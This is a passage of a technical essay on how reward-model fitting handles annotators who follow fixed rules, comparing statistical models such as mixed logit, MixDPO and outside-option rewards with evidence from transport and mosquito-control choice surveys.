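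A developer who knows $\eta$ can correct for guessing by subtracting $(1-\eta)/2$ from each observed share and dividing the result by $\eta$. If 20% of annotators always click left and the true gap is 1, this raises the fitted gap from 0.78 to 1. The same correction makes the fit worse when the problem is avoidance. If a developer treated the avoiders' 30% of labels as guesses, C's lead over B would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07, while B's lead over A would rise from the correct value of 1 to 1.59. The correction fails because the mixture assumes that annotators are equally likely to guess on every pair, but avoiders follow their rule only when C is on offer.

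Both papers use their formulas to study how developers should monitor and pay annotators, so their evidence is about checks on annotators, not the accuracy of a fitted reward model.

### Checks built on the mixture

One way to estimate $\eta$ is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the expert prefers the first response, and let $\bar c$ be the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$ over pairs. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability $(1+\bar c\,\eta)/2$. When $p$ is near $\tfrac12$ for most pairs, $\bar c$ is small and the agreement rate changes little with effort. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test given the true preference probabilities needs 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate.

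They propose giving annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator contradicts their first answer with probability $\delta/2$, the two labels agree with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

Suppose the expert and a careful annotator each have a 73.1% chance of preferring the better response on every pair. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert on 60.7% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 58.5%. Distinguishing the two with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 5,700 inspected labels. If careful annotators repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the first annotator gives the same answer on 90% of repeats and the second on 82%, and about 200 repeats are enough to distinguish them.

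That advantage depends on what produces the 73.1%. If people have stable but different preferences, each person will tend to repeat their answer. If everyone's judgement fluctuates each time, a careful annotator repeats only 60.7% of their answers, and repeats are no more informative than the expert. The high consistency in *PARIKSHA* suggests that stable preferences matter more.

Golden questions are pairs with a known answer that the developer hides among the others. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues argue that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets, when the model was tested on the 10% of pairs where it was most certain, it matched the human label more than 90% of the time.

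They then tested 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the other questions than those who missed at least one. This difference was larger than with undisguised instructions such as "Please select the first option", which someone who always clicks the first option would pass.

The table shows how these checks would treat people who follow a rule strictly, if the software places responses at random.

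| Annotator | Same pair again, same sides | Same pair again, sides swapped | Golden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Agrees half the time | Agrees half the time | Half right |
| Always clicks left | Always agrees | Never agrees | Half right |
| Never chooses a refusal | Passes | Passes | Wrong only where a refusal is the right answer |
| Always answers "neither" | Always agrees | Always agrees | Wrong whenever one response is plainly good |

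Repeating a question with the responses on the same sides makes left-clickers look perfectly careful, so it is worse than useless for detecting them. Only golden questions can catch avoiders, but selecting golden questions with a reward model tends to remove the ones that would catch them. In the running example, C wins 51.2% of pooled comparisons with B, so a reward model trained on those labels would be almost maximally uncertain about that pair and would never select it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the candidates afterwards, but experts can't restore a pair that the model has already dropped.

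Developers can also pay a bonus for passing, but this encourages annotators to do only enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the developer's loss, compared with observing effort directly, shrinks with the number $n$ of monitored labels as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for such a bonus and as $1/n$ for pay proportional to the score. Going from 100 monitored labels to 400 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with proportional pay. Either scheme may discourage shortcuts, but a sincere avoider already passes most of the questions, so neither gives that person a reason to change.

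### Position terms and annotator offsets

A model can account for annotators who choose by screen position by giving each annotator $a$ their own position default $b_a$, so that the log odds of choosing the left response are $b_a + r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}$. For someone who always clicks left, the estimate of $b_a$ grows without limit and their labels stop affecting the rewards. A single $b$ shared by all annotators helps much less. If 20% of annotators always click left and the true reward gap between two responses is 1, adding a shared $b$ raises the fitted gap only from 0.78 to 0.82, because the model then assigns everyone the same mild preference for the left, although most annotators have none and the rest always click left.

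Annotators also differ in how generous they are. Suppose annotator $a$ adds the same offset $\gamma_a$ to every response. In a pairwise comparison, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_1+\gamma_a}}{e^{r_1+\gamma_a}+e^{r_2+\gamma_a}} = \frac{e^{\gamma_a}e^{r_1}}{e^{\gamma_a}\left(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}\right)} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

No estimation method can therefore recover $\gamma_a$ from forced choices.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, use an offset that doesn't cancel. Eight psychiatric clinicians rated five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise preferences, ignoring ties, and fitted a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model:

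$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The slope $\alpha_a$ works like an inverse temperature, and the offset $\gamma_a$ applies to the difference between the answers. Penalties pull the offsets towards 0 and the slopes towards 1, and fixed limits keep both from becoming extreme.

This offset is hard to interpret because it favours whichever answer the formula lists first. For two equally good answers and an offset of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that $i$ beats $j$ and a 73% chance that $j$ beats $i$. The two probabilities add up to 1 only if the offset is zero or the order represents something, such as which answer was shown on the left. The clinicians rated all five answers on one screen in random order, so the pairs had no such order.

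All eight clinicians had positive offsets. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to single out one favourite answer. The offsets could also come from the order in which the analysis lists the answers in each pair. If the higher-rated answer always comes first, a positive offset makes every label more likely, and as the offset grows, the fitted gap between two answers shrinks towards half its ordinary Bradley-Terry value.

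Lamparth and colleagues compared the models by checking where each one ranked the answer that the question's writer considered best. The hierarchical model always placed it in the top three, while the plain model ranked it last for at least one question. They concede that this measure is not ideal. It also doesn't separate the effect of the slope from that of the offset, and some of the question writers were among the eight raters.

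Neither an offset nor a slope can represent avoidance. That takes a term for the kind of response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,a) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + \kappa_a(k_1 - k_2)\big),$$

where $k$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A large negative $\kappa_a$ describes someone who never picks refusals. The term cancels when both responses are refusals, so the model predicts an ordinary choice between them. As with an exclusion set, the analyst has to name the kind in advance.

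### Mixed logit and MixDPO

Annotators who give only a few labels don't provide enough data for a separate $\kappa_a$. A mixed logit instead estimates how such coefficients vary across people. If $z_{at}$ lists the differences in features between the two responses in annotator $a$'s comparison $t$, listing the chosen response first, the probability of all that person's labels is

$$L_a = \int \prod_{t} \sigma\big(\beta^\top z_{at}\big)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta,$$

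where $f$ is the distribution of coefficients. A latent class model is the special case in which $f$ consists of a few points.

Analysts usually choose a normal distribution for tastes that can be positive or negative, and a log-normal one for tastes that can only have one sign, such as sensitivity to price. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions. However, this result holds only if the analyst is free to choose $f$, and a normal distribution fits poorly when a group of people never choose a particular option.

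In the running example, the log odds of choosing C over B are 1 for 70% of annotators and minus infinity for the rest. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 2.32 reproduces C's overall share of 51.2% and the chance that two labels from the same person agree. Its predictions for 20 comparisons per person are nevertheless far off:

| Annotators who, in 20 comparisons of B with C | Actual share | Normal distribution |
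|---|---|---|
| Never choose C | 30.0% | 8.3% |
| Always choose C | 0.1% | 9.3% |

A logistic probability never reaches 0, so the distribution can only approximate annotators who avoid C by spreading out. Because the distribution is symmetric, a wider spread also implies that some annotators almost always choose C, and hardly any do. Adding a separate class for those who avoid C solves this, but makes the model partly a latent class model.

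Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot has become to produce it since training began. If $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the two methods minimise

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \text{MixDPO: } -\log E_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

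DPO fixes $\beta$, usually at 0.1. MixDPO draws it from a log-normal or gamma distribution and learns that distribution during training.

Both distributions allow only positive values of $\beta$, so the model assumes that everyone prefers the same response and that people differ only in how decisively they prefer it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that this covers disagreement about the strength of preferences but not about what makes a response good. MixDPO can therefore represent annotators who guess, with $\beta$ near zero, but not annotators who follow a rule about content. It also draws a new $\beta$ for each comparison instead of one for each annotator, so it cannot use runs of identical choices by the same person.

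MixDPO in effect replaces the logistic curve with one that has flatter tails, so labels that strongly contradict the chatbot's current scores have less influence. With the gamma distribution that training starts from, a label that contradicts a score difference of 100 has about a sixth of the influence it has in ordinary DPO. This could limit the influence of avoiders once the chatbot strongly favours C, but it would limit honest dissent in the same way.

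Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on three datasets. For 425 test prompts per dataset, GPT-4-Turbo judged the trained model's answer against the answer the same model gave before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
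| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's main result is the gamma version's gain of 11.2 points over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. A second set of results in the appendix shows a gain of only 5.3 points in the same setting, from 58.7% with DPO to 64.0% with the gamma version. On Anthropic HH, the gamma version scores 11 and 17 points below DPO. The log-normal version does better than DPO in every row, but the difference is statistically significant only in the first.

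It is also unclear how much of the gains come from learning how preferences vary. In the appendix, a log-normal distribution with fixed parameters had a win rate of 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, compared with 61.0% when the parameters were learned. But for the gamma distribution, learning them raised the win rate from 49.7% to 64.0%.

Imai and colleagues also suggest using the learned variance of $\beta$ to measure how much preferences vary within a dataset. The variance fell fastest on Anthropic HH, which had about 115 annotators, while PRISM had more than 1,500. Since MixDPO doesn't use the annotators' identities, the variance could also reflect differences between prompts or in the scale of the scores.

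### A reward for "neither"

None of these models gives always-reject behaviour an outcome of its own. Rho and Lee do this by adding an outside option and fixing its reward at zero. If annotators see $J$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_J$, then

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

Each $R_i$ measures a response's quality relative to the standard annotators apply to that prompt. A positive value means the average annotator finds the response acceptable. $R_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's share to the share for "neither", so the labels determine the zero point of the reward scale, which Bradley-Terry labels leave undetermined.

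Rho and Lee tested the model on simulated labels. A small language model wrote endings for film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored them between −1 and 1. The simulation added random errors to the scores of two endings and the outside option, then selected the option with the highest total. They then used the reward model in best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

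With one candidate per prompt, this procedure selected a bad ending that the reward model rated acceptable on 104 of 1,000 prompts. With 32 candidates, it did so on 210, because more candidates give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Rho and Lee's alternative generates 16 candidates, stops if the best one clears a threshold, and otherwise generates 16 more and applies a higher threshold. If none clears it, the system can decline to answer. This reduced the errors from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Both procedures used the outside-option reward model, so the result shows what a developer can do with an acceptability score, not that the model ranks responses better than a Bradley-Terry fit.

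The simulation contained no annotators who always answer "neither", and such annotators would distort the acceptability threshold. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 1. Ordinary annotators answer "neither" 15.5% of the time. If 20% of annotators always answer "neither", the overall share of "neither" answers rises to 32.4% and the fitted reward for each response falls to 0.04. Once more than 21% of annotators always answer "neither", the model rates both responses unacceptable, although most annotators would accept them.

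The developer can't correct this by moving the threshold, because always-rejecters lower the rewards of good responses more than those of bad ones. If both rewards are −1, the same 20% of always-rejecters lower them only to −1.36. Discarding some of the "neither" labels fails for the same reason, since it shifts every reward equally. Halving their number, for example, adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to each reward, and Rho and Lee warn that changing the shares of the labels biases the rewards. They recommend treating a high share of "neither" as a sign that the chatbot needs improvement, but always-rejecters raise that share however good the chatbot is.

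An offset for each annotator works better here, because the outside option stops it from cancelling:

$$P(\text{neither} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j+\gamma_a}}.$$

For an annotator who always rejects, the individual parameter $\gamma_a$ goes to minus infinity, and the learned rewards depend only on the other annotators' choices. A hurdle class has much the same effect without a separate parameter for each annotator.

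### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy for hidden context, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The probability of a label is then the chance that a draw from one distribution exceeds a draw from the other. If the distributions are normal, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

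$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the running example, no set of single scores can match the pooled labels. Distributions can. If we fix the mean of A at 0 and that of B at 1, and assume that A and B have equal spreads, only one solution fits:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half a standard deviation |
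|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.15 | −0.57 |
| B | 1 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| C | 1.11 | 3.56 | −0.67 |

C now has the highest mean, as it should, and its large standard deviation indicates the disagreement. But we can't tell from the model that the disagreement comes from a minority who never choose C, because a population with a wide range of sincere opinions about C could produce the same numbers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic HH, which combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. The reward model was trained without information about which goal applied to each label, but it predicted more uncertain scores where the goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, exploit that conflict. Penalising uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

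With avoiders, the same penalty could backfire. Subtracting a twentieth of a standard deviation from each mean is enough to put C below B, and subtracting half a standard deviation puts it below A as well (last column). A cautious developer would then give the 30% something close to a veto over C, whether they object to it on principle or only want to finish quickly.

The final table compares the models. "As noise" means a model can reduce the weight of such labels but cannot describe the rule behind them.

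| Model | Always-choose | Always-reject | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator temperature | One side: as noise. One kind: no | No | No |
| Careful-or-random mixture | One side: as noise. One kind: no | No | No |
| Position term for each annotator | One side: yes. One kind: no | No | No |
| Offset and slope for each annotator | One side: only if the offset follows screen position. One kind: no | No | No |
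| Term for a named kind, for each annotator | One side: no. One kind: yes | Only if "neither" is an option with its own term | Yes |
| Mixed logit with a normal spread of tastes | One kind: roughly | Roughly, if "neither" is an option | Roughly |
| MixDPO | One side: as noise. One kind: no | No | No |
| Outside option with one threshold for everyone | No | Records it, but lowers every reward | No |
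| Outside option with an offset for each annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Distributional preference learning | Only as a wider spread | No | Only as a wider spread for the avoided kind |

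## Evidence from choice surveys

Which of these models a developer needs depends on how often people follow fixed rules and how much those rules distort estimates. Most of the direct evidence comes from choice surveys about transport, health and the environment. All the survey results in this section come from that research, not from studies of reward models.

In a choice survey, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a slow, cheap journey and a fast, expensive one. The analyst then fits a logit model in which a journey's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives the value of time, the amount people would pay to save an hour. Planners use it to judge whether a new road is worth building. In this section, changes in the value of time show how much rule-followers can shift an estimate.

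### Rule-following in four transport surveys

Hess and colleagues (2010) looked for non-trading, lexicographic choice and inconsistent choice in a comparison of four datasets. In lexicographic choice, a person decides by one attribute alone, such as by always taking the cheapest journey. A person chooses inconsistently if, for example, they pay 50 kroner per hour saved in one task but refuse to pay 30 kroner per hour saved in another.

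The Danish survey offered pairs of unnamed journeys that differed only in time and cost. In South Yorkshire, car and bus users chose between their usual transport and a new tram, the Supertram. Two Australian surveys about road pricing offered three routes, one based on a recent trip the respondent had made.

| Survey | People | Choices each | Non-traders | Largest lexicographic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
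| Denmark | 2,197 | Up to 8 | 1.1% | Always cheapest, 15.9% |
| South Yorkshire, car users | 99 | 12 | 62.6% | Always cheapest, 21.2% |
| South Yorkshire, bus users | 197 | 12 | 20.8% | Always cheapest, 27.4% |
| Australia, first survey | 466 | 16 | 5.2% | Always lowest toll, 16.3% |
| Australia, second survey | 573 | 16 | 19.4% | Always lowest toll, 44.3% |

Only 1% of the Danish respondents always chose the journey in the same position, but 22% always chose the cheaper journey or always chose the faster one. Among South Yorkshire car users, 46% always chose the car and 16% always chose the tram. Noise from building the tram had disturbed many respondents, so some may have chosen the car to oppose the project.

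Hess and colleagues suggest that people had less scope for apparent rule-following in the first Australian survey because each made 16 choices. The number of choices can't be the whole explanation, because people in the second survey also made 16 and were almost four times as likely to be non-traders. Hess and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the second group's lack of experience with toll roads.

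Inconsistency was common even in the simplest survey. About 54% of the Danes rejected at least one price per hour that was lower than a price they accepted elsewhere. In South Yorkshire, the last two tasks repeated earlier ones. When the original task was nine places earlier, 14% of people changed their answer, compared with only 5% when it was three places earlier. Learning may explain some of the difference, but people may also have remembered the more recent answer. A labelling project that repeats pairs too soon could therefore be testing memory rather than consistency.

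### What differs when people label responses

The Danish survey is the closest match to chatbot comparisons, because chatbot responses usually have no names. But non-trading ranged from 1% to 63% across these transport surveys, so a developer can't use any of them, including the Danish one, to estimate how many annotators follow a rule.

The responses that annotators compare also have no prices. A survey designer who suspects that someone always takes the cheapest journey can test this by offering a much faster one for slightly more money. Improving a refusal by a known amount is harder. Without a price, the bias can't be expressed in a common unit such as kroner per hour.

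Annotators may label hundreds of pairs, whereas survey respondents make eight to 16 choices. But only pairs that test a rule help show whether an annotator follows it. If an annotator labels 400 pairs and 2% of them compare a refusal with a real answer, we can judge whether this person avoids refusals from only eight choices, which is no more than the Danish survey had.

### How deleting people moves the estimates

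Hess and colleagues refitted a standard logit after removing each group. The Danish results were:

| People in the data | Number | Value of time, kroner per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.9 |
| Without non-traders | 2,173 | 37.9 |
| Without those who always chose the cheapest | 1,848 | 56.1 |
| Without those who always chose the fastest | 2,072 | 28.3 |
| Without either of these two groups | 1,723 | 44.2 |
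| Without any non-trading, lexicographic or inconsistent people | 545 | 37.2 |

The last estimate is close to the first, but Hess and colleagues call this a coincidence. The groups shift the estimate in different directions, and here their effects cancel.

Lexicographic respondents have a large effect because their choices limit their value of time on one side only. If one journey costs $\Delta C$ more than the other and saves $\Delta T$ hours, choosing it means accepting a price of $\Delta C/\Delta T$ per hour. For a consistent person with value of time $v$,

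$$\text{highest price accepted} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \text{lowest price refused}.$$

Someone who always takes the cheaper journey never accepts a price, so $v$ could be anything below the lowest price on offer. The logit's estimate of $v$ for such people depends on its assumptions about everyone's tastes. Similarly, the labels of an annotator who never picks a refusal put an upper limit on the reward for refusals but no lower limit.

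A very small number of respondents can change an estimate. Only two of the 197 South Yorkshire bus users always chose the tram, but removing them lowered the estimated value of time on the bus from £0.96 to £0.77 an hour. Among car users, removing those who always chose the car lowered the estimate from £4.82 to £4.17, and removing those who always chose the tram raised it to £6.62. These changes were larger, but the original estimate for car users was also much less certain, with a standard error almost half its size.

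With the Australian data, Hess and colleagues also tried keeping every respondent and adding a constant for any route with a toll. Without the constant, the model can account for an objection to tolls in principle only as a strong dislike of each dollar of toll, which lowers the estimated value of people's time. In the second survey, adding the constant raised commuters' value of time in free-flowing traffic, measured against tolls, from 9.57 to 16.90 Australian dollars an hour. Deleting everyone who always chose the lowest toll raised it only to 13.09.

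The same constant worked less predictably in the first survey, where it lowered that value from 17.39 to 15.31 but raised the value of time in slow traffic from 15.09 to 20.17. A reward model could include a similar constant for refusals, so that an objection to refusals doesn't lower the reward for short responses. The Australian results suggest that this constant may not remove the bias and that its effect on other features is worth checking.

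### Counting rule-followers by eye

Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, show that an ordinary logit also produces seemingly lexicographic patterns and predicts how often they should occur. Someone with an unbroken run of such choices may therefore not be following a rule. In their data, however, far more people answered lexicographically than the model predicted, and fewer than predicted changed their answer when the same task was repeated.

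The Danish data show a similar excess. Among the 1,676 people who answered all eight tasks, a logit with the same tastes for everyone assigns their chosen journeys an average probability of about 51%, barely above chance. Of these people, 229 chose the cheaper journey all eight times, compared with about seven expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each task.

This rules out identical tastes combined with random error, but it doesn't show that anyone followed a rule. Suppose each person has their own probability $p$ of choosing the cheaper journey, the same in every task, and that all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally common. The share of people who choose the cheaper journey $T$ times out of $T$ is then

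$$\int_0^1 p^T\,dp = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

With eight tasks, this gives 11% who always choose the cheaper journey and 11% who always choose the faster one. The total of 22% is higher than the 20% in the Danish data, although nobody in this example follows a rule. The total would be 12% with 16 tasks and 2% with 100. Rouwendal and Blaeij likewise extended their logit model to allow for differences between people, as well as memory and classes of lexicographic respondents.

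An unbroken run of choices can also fit several rules at once. For example, someone who always keeps to their usual untolled route also always chooses the lowest toll. Among the 304 commuters in the second Australian survey, there were 54 cases of non-trading and 250 cases of apparent lexicographic choice, counting each of five attributes separately. These cases came from only 137 people, who each fitted more than two patterns on average.

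Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, looked for the reasons behind such answers by comparing them with answers to other questions in three Norwegian surveys. Before making their choices, people rated how much the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute mattered to them. The levels were typically within 25% of those on their usual journey. A large majority of people who then chose by one attribute had rated the difference in that attribute "very important". Choosing by travel time alone was also more common among people with higher incomes and longer journeys.

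Killi and colleagues conclude that most lexicographic answers came from strong preferences and a range of options too narrow to make people trade one attribute for another. They cite other studies in which more people began to trade when offered larger compensation. But they can't rule out that some people were simplifying the task. One of their questions also asked people, after they had chosen, which attributes had mattered, so some of those answers may be rationalisations.

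*Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* reaches a similar conclusion about Dutch surveys from 1988 and 1997. It finds that people simply weighing time against cost might explain by far the most choices, particularly if they care more about losses than about equal gains.

A raw count of unbroken runs therefore doesn't reliably show how many annotators follow a rule, nor does it justify dismissing the problem. Developers should compare the count with what a model with varying tastes predicts for the same number of relevant pairs, and check which other rules fit the same labels. Where possible, they should also show annotators a pair in which following the rule means choosing a plainly worse response.

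### Whether to delete them

Brown and colleagues cite a 2006 paper in *Health Economics* by Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere, who strongly advise against deletion because researchers would have to decide in advance whose choices are valid, which can bias the results. Killi and colleagues add that deletion throws away information and can bias the estimates if the deleted respondents simply have strong preferences.

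The case for deleting respondents who don't weigh the options is that a logit can't describe their behaviour, so keeping them distorts its estimates for everyone else. Hess and colleagues would keep sincere respondents and remove the rest, but they call current methods for telling the two groups apart rudimentary. For the Danish data, they lean towards removal because it improved the fit and barely changed the sample's demographics.

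Neither reason is convincing. A logit will usually fit better after an analyst removes people whose choices it can't explain, whether or not those people were sincere. Two samples can also have the same mix of ages and incomes but different preferences, especially when the analyst selected one of them based on people's choices.

Deleting annotators who always make the same choice can introduce bias. Suppose no annotator follows a rule, but their probability $p$ of preferring a real answer to a refusal varies, with density $2p$ between 0 and 1. On average, they choose the real answer 66.7% of the time, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.69. After eight comparisons each, 20% of annotators have always chosen the real answer and 2.2% have always chosen the refusal. If the developer deletes both groups, the remaining annotators choose the real answer 60% of the time, and the fitted gap falls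 to 0.41.

If the people with unbroken runs were instead bored and repeating one kind of answer, 60% would be the right figure for people who were paying attention, and keeping the others would overstate the gap. The labels are identical in both cases, so deletion is easier to defend when there is separate evidence of inattention, such as failure on golden questions with obvious answers. The Danish survey included such a check, a task in which one journey was better in every respect, and its analysts excluded anyone who failed it.

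### Mosquito control in Madison

Brown and colleagues kept every respondent and modelled their decision rules instead. Their 2009 web survey asked homeowners in Madison, Wisconsin, to choose between two mosquito-control programmes or neither. Each programme would cost $10 to $200 a year in property tax and targeted nuisance mosquitoes, mosquitoes that carry West Nile virus, or both. Each person made three choices at the current disease risk of one case a year per 250,000 people, three at ten times that risk and three at a hundred times.

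In the raw answers, 47% of people never chose "neither", which left the status quo in place, and 9% always did. Another 6% rejected every programme at low and medium risk but accepted at least one when the risk was high. Brown and colleagues' preferred model uses exclusion sets, which list the options each class never chooses. It has three classes:

- 46% never choose the status quo;
- 39% weigh all the options in the ordinary way;
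- 15% always choose the status quo at low and medium risk but weigh the options when the risk is high.

The table compares it with the alternatives. Lower BIC values are better.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit for everyone | 10 | −2,405 | 4,866 |
| Three unrestricted classes | 32 | −1,847 | 3,872 |
| Four unrestricted classes | 43 | −1,829 | 3,897 |
| One class never chooses the status quo, two unrestricted | 29 | −1,849 | 3,859 |
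| Preferred model | 23 | −1,851 | 3,830 |
| As preferred, but the third class rejects everything at every risk level | 20 | −1,877 | 3,865 |

The last BIC value follows from the log-likelihood and number of parameters. The paper prints 3,936, which does not.

The last two rows show why the exact form of a rule matters. A class defined as people who reject everything at all risk levels excludes the 6% who changed their minds when the risk was high. Similarly, some chatbot annotators might reject every response to medical questions but judge other responses with care, and a developer who looked only for annotators who reject everything would miss them.

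The exclusion sets also made class membership clearer. In the preferred model, 16% of people had a probability between 1% and 99% of belonging to a given class, compared with 23% in the model with three unrestricted classes.

Modelling the rules changed the valuations considerably. Dividing a programme's coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the amount people would pay to have it instead of the status quo. For the programme against both kinds of mosquito at high risk, that amount is $268 a year in the single logit, more than any price in the survey, but only $145 in the ordinary class. The main reason is that estimated sensitivity to cost is almost three times as high in the ordinary class as in the single logit.

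People who never choose the status quo have no such figure, so to include everyone, Brown and colleagues valued the other programmes relative to one that controlled only nuisance mosquitoes. In all six combinations of programme and risk, the exclusion-set model gave a significantly lower value than the single logit. But the cost coefficient for the 46% who never choose the status quo was not significantly different from zero. Money values are calculated by dividing by that coefficient, so averages that include this class are unreliable.

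Unlike most labelling projects, this survey had some independent evidence about why people followed the rule. The researchers measured mosquito numbers near people's homes. People with more mosquitoes nearby, and those who spent more time outdoors, were more likely to belong to the class that never chose the status quo. This suggests that many of them sincerely wanted mosquito control. The evidence is weak, though, because both results were significant only at the 10% level and the model tested several other characteristics.

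Two earlier studies also modelled such people instead of excluding them. According to Brown and colleagues, von Haefen and co-authors applied hurdle models to both survey answers and records of real choices, and these models balanced fit and simplicity better than a standard or mixed logit. The value of the conservation plan in their survey still depended on assumptions about people who never chose it.

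In their study of genetically modified food, Michael Burton and Dan Rigby used latent classes to separate opponents of the technology from people who preferred the status quo whatever the alternatives. This separation changed the interpretation of the answers.

### Mixing decision rules

In a 2011 paper on mixed decision rules, Hess and colleagues tested four latent class models in which some people choose by a different process. One was the Danish model with classes that always choose the cheaper or the faster journey.

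Another study used elimination by aspects, in which people discard options that fail on one attribute, then on another, until one option remains. In the version that fitted best, when people consider time or fare, they keep only the options that are best on that attribute. The data came from 996 British rail travellers who made eight choices each.

A third model included people who try to minimise regret. If $x_{ik}$ is the level of attribute $k$ for option $i$ and $\beta_k$ is its weight, the regret from choosing $i$ is

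$$R_i = \max_{j \ne i} \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \beta_k(x_{jk} - x_{ik})\big).$$

Regret therefore depends on the rival that does best on the attributes where it beats $i$. The attributes where $i$ is better don't count.

The table shows the share of people in these special classes and how much the classes improved the log-likelihood, in models with and without taste variation within the ordinary class.

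| Special classes | Share, same tastes | Share, varying tastes | Improvement, same tastes | Improvement, varying tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheaper or always faster | 19.2% | 9.6% | 896 | 10 |
| Elimination by aspects | 28.7% | 11.9% | 522 | 96 |
| Regret minimisation | 39.0% | 32.4% | 226 | 181 |

In every case, some apparent rule-followers moved back to the ordinary class once its members could have different tastes. Three other versions of elimination by aspects had shares of 7% to 9% when everyone in the ordinary class had the same tastes, but disappeared when tastes could vary.

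The interpretation of a class can also change with the model's assumptions about tastes. In the regret model with identical tastes within each class, the regret class had a coefficient of −14.3 on the logarithm of the fare, which suggested that its members were very sensitive to price. The coefficient shrank to −1.4 when tastes could vary within the ordinary class. An analyst using only the first model could have mistaken an effect of its restrictions for unusual price sensitivity among regret minimisers.

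In the fourth model, British commuters could judge fares and travel times as gains or losses relative to different reference points. When everyone had to use the same reference point, the model fitted best with people's stated ideal journey, rather than their current or acceptable one. In the mixture, however, only 14% used their ideal journey, while 20% used an acceptable one, 24% used their current one and 41% used no reference point. The mixture improved the log-likelihood by 296 over the model without reference points. Hess and colleagues did not test a version with varying tastes, so some of these classes might shrink too.

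Hess and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement in all these models could come simply from taking into account that the same person made several choices. They also say they can't be certain that the processes in their models exist in the data, or are as common as the estimates suggest.

### Better fit and more accurate preferences

An improvement in fit is weak evidence of how much closer an estimate is to people's real preferences, as Hess and colleagues' four models of the Danish data illustrate. The values of time are in kroner per hour. In models with rule classes, they describe only the ordinary class.

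| Model | Log-likelihood | Mean value of time | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes | −8,926 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Same tastes, with rule classes | −8,030 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Varying tastes | −7,361 | 89 | 28 | 268 |
| Varying tastes, with rule classes | −7,350 | 71 | 35 | 126 |

Allowing tastes to vary greatly improves the fit but moves the mean and median in opposite directions. Adding rule classes to that model improves the log-likelihood by only 10, yet it lowers the mean by a fifth and halves the standard deviation. Without the rule classes, the model can fit people who always choose the faster or cheaper journey only by assigning some of them extreme tastes. Hess and colleagues note that the result also depends on assuming that tastes follow a log-normal distribution.

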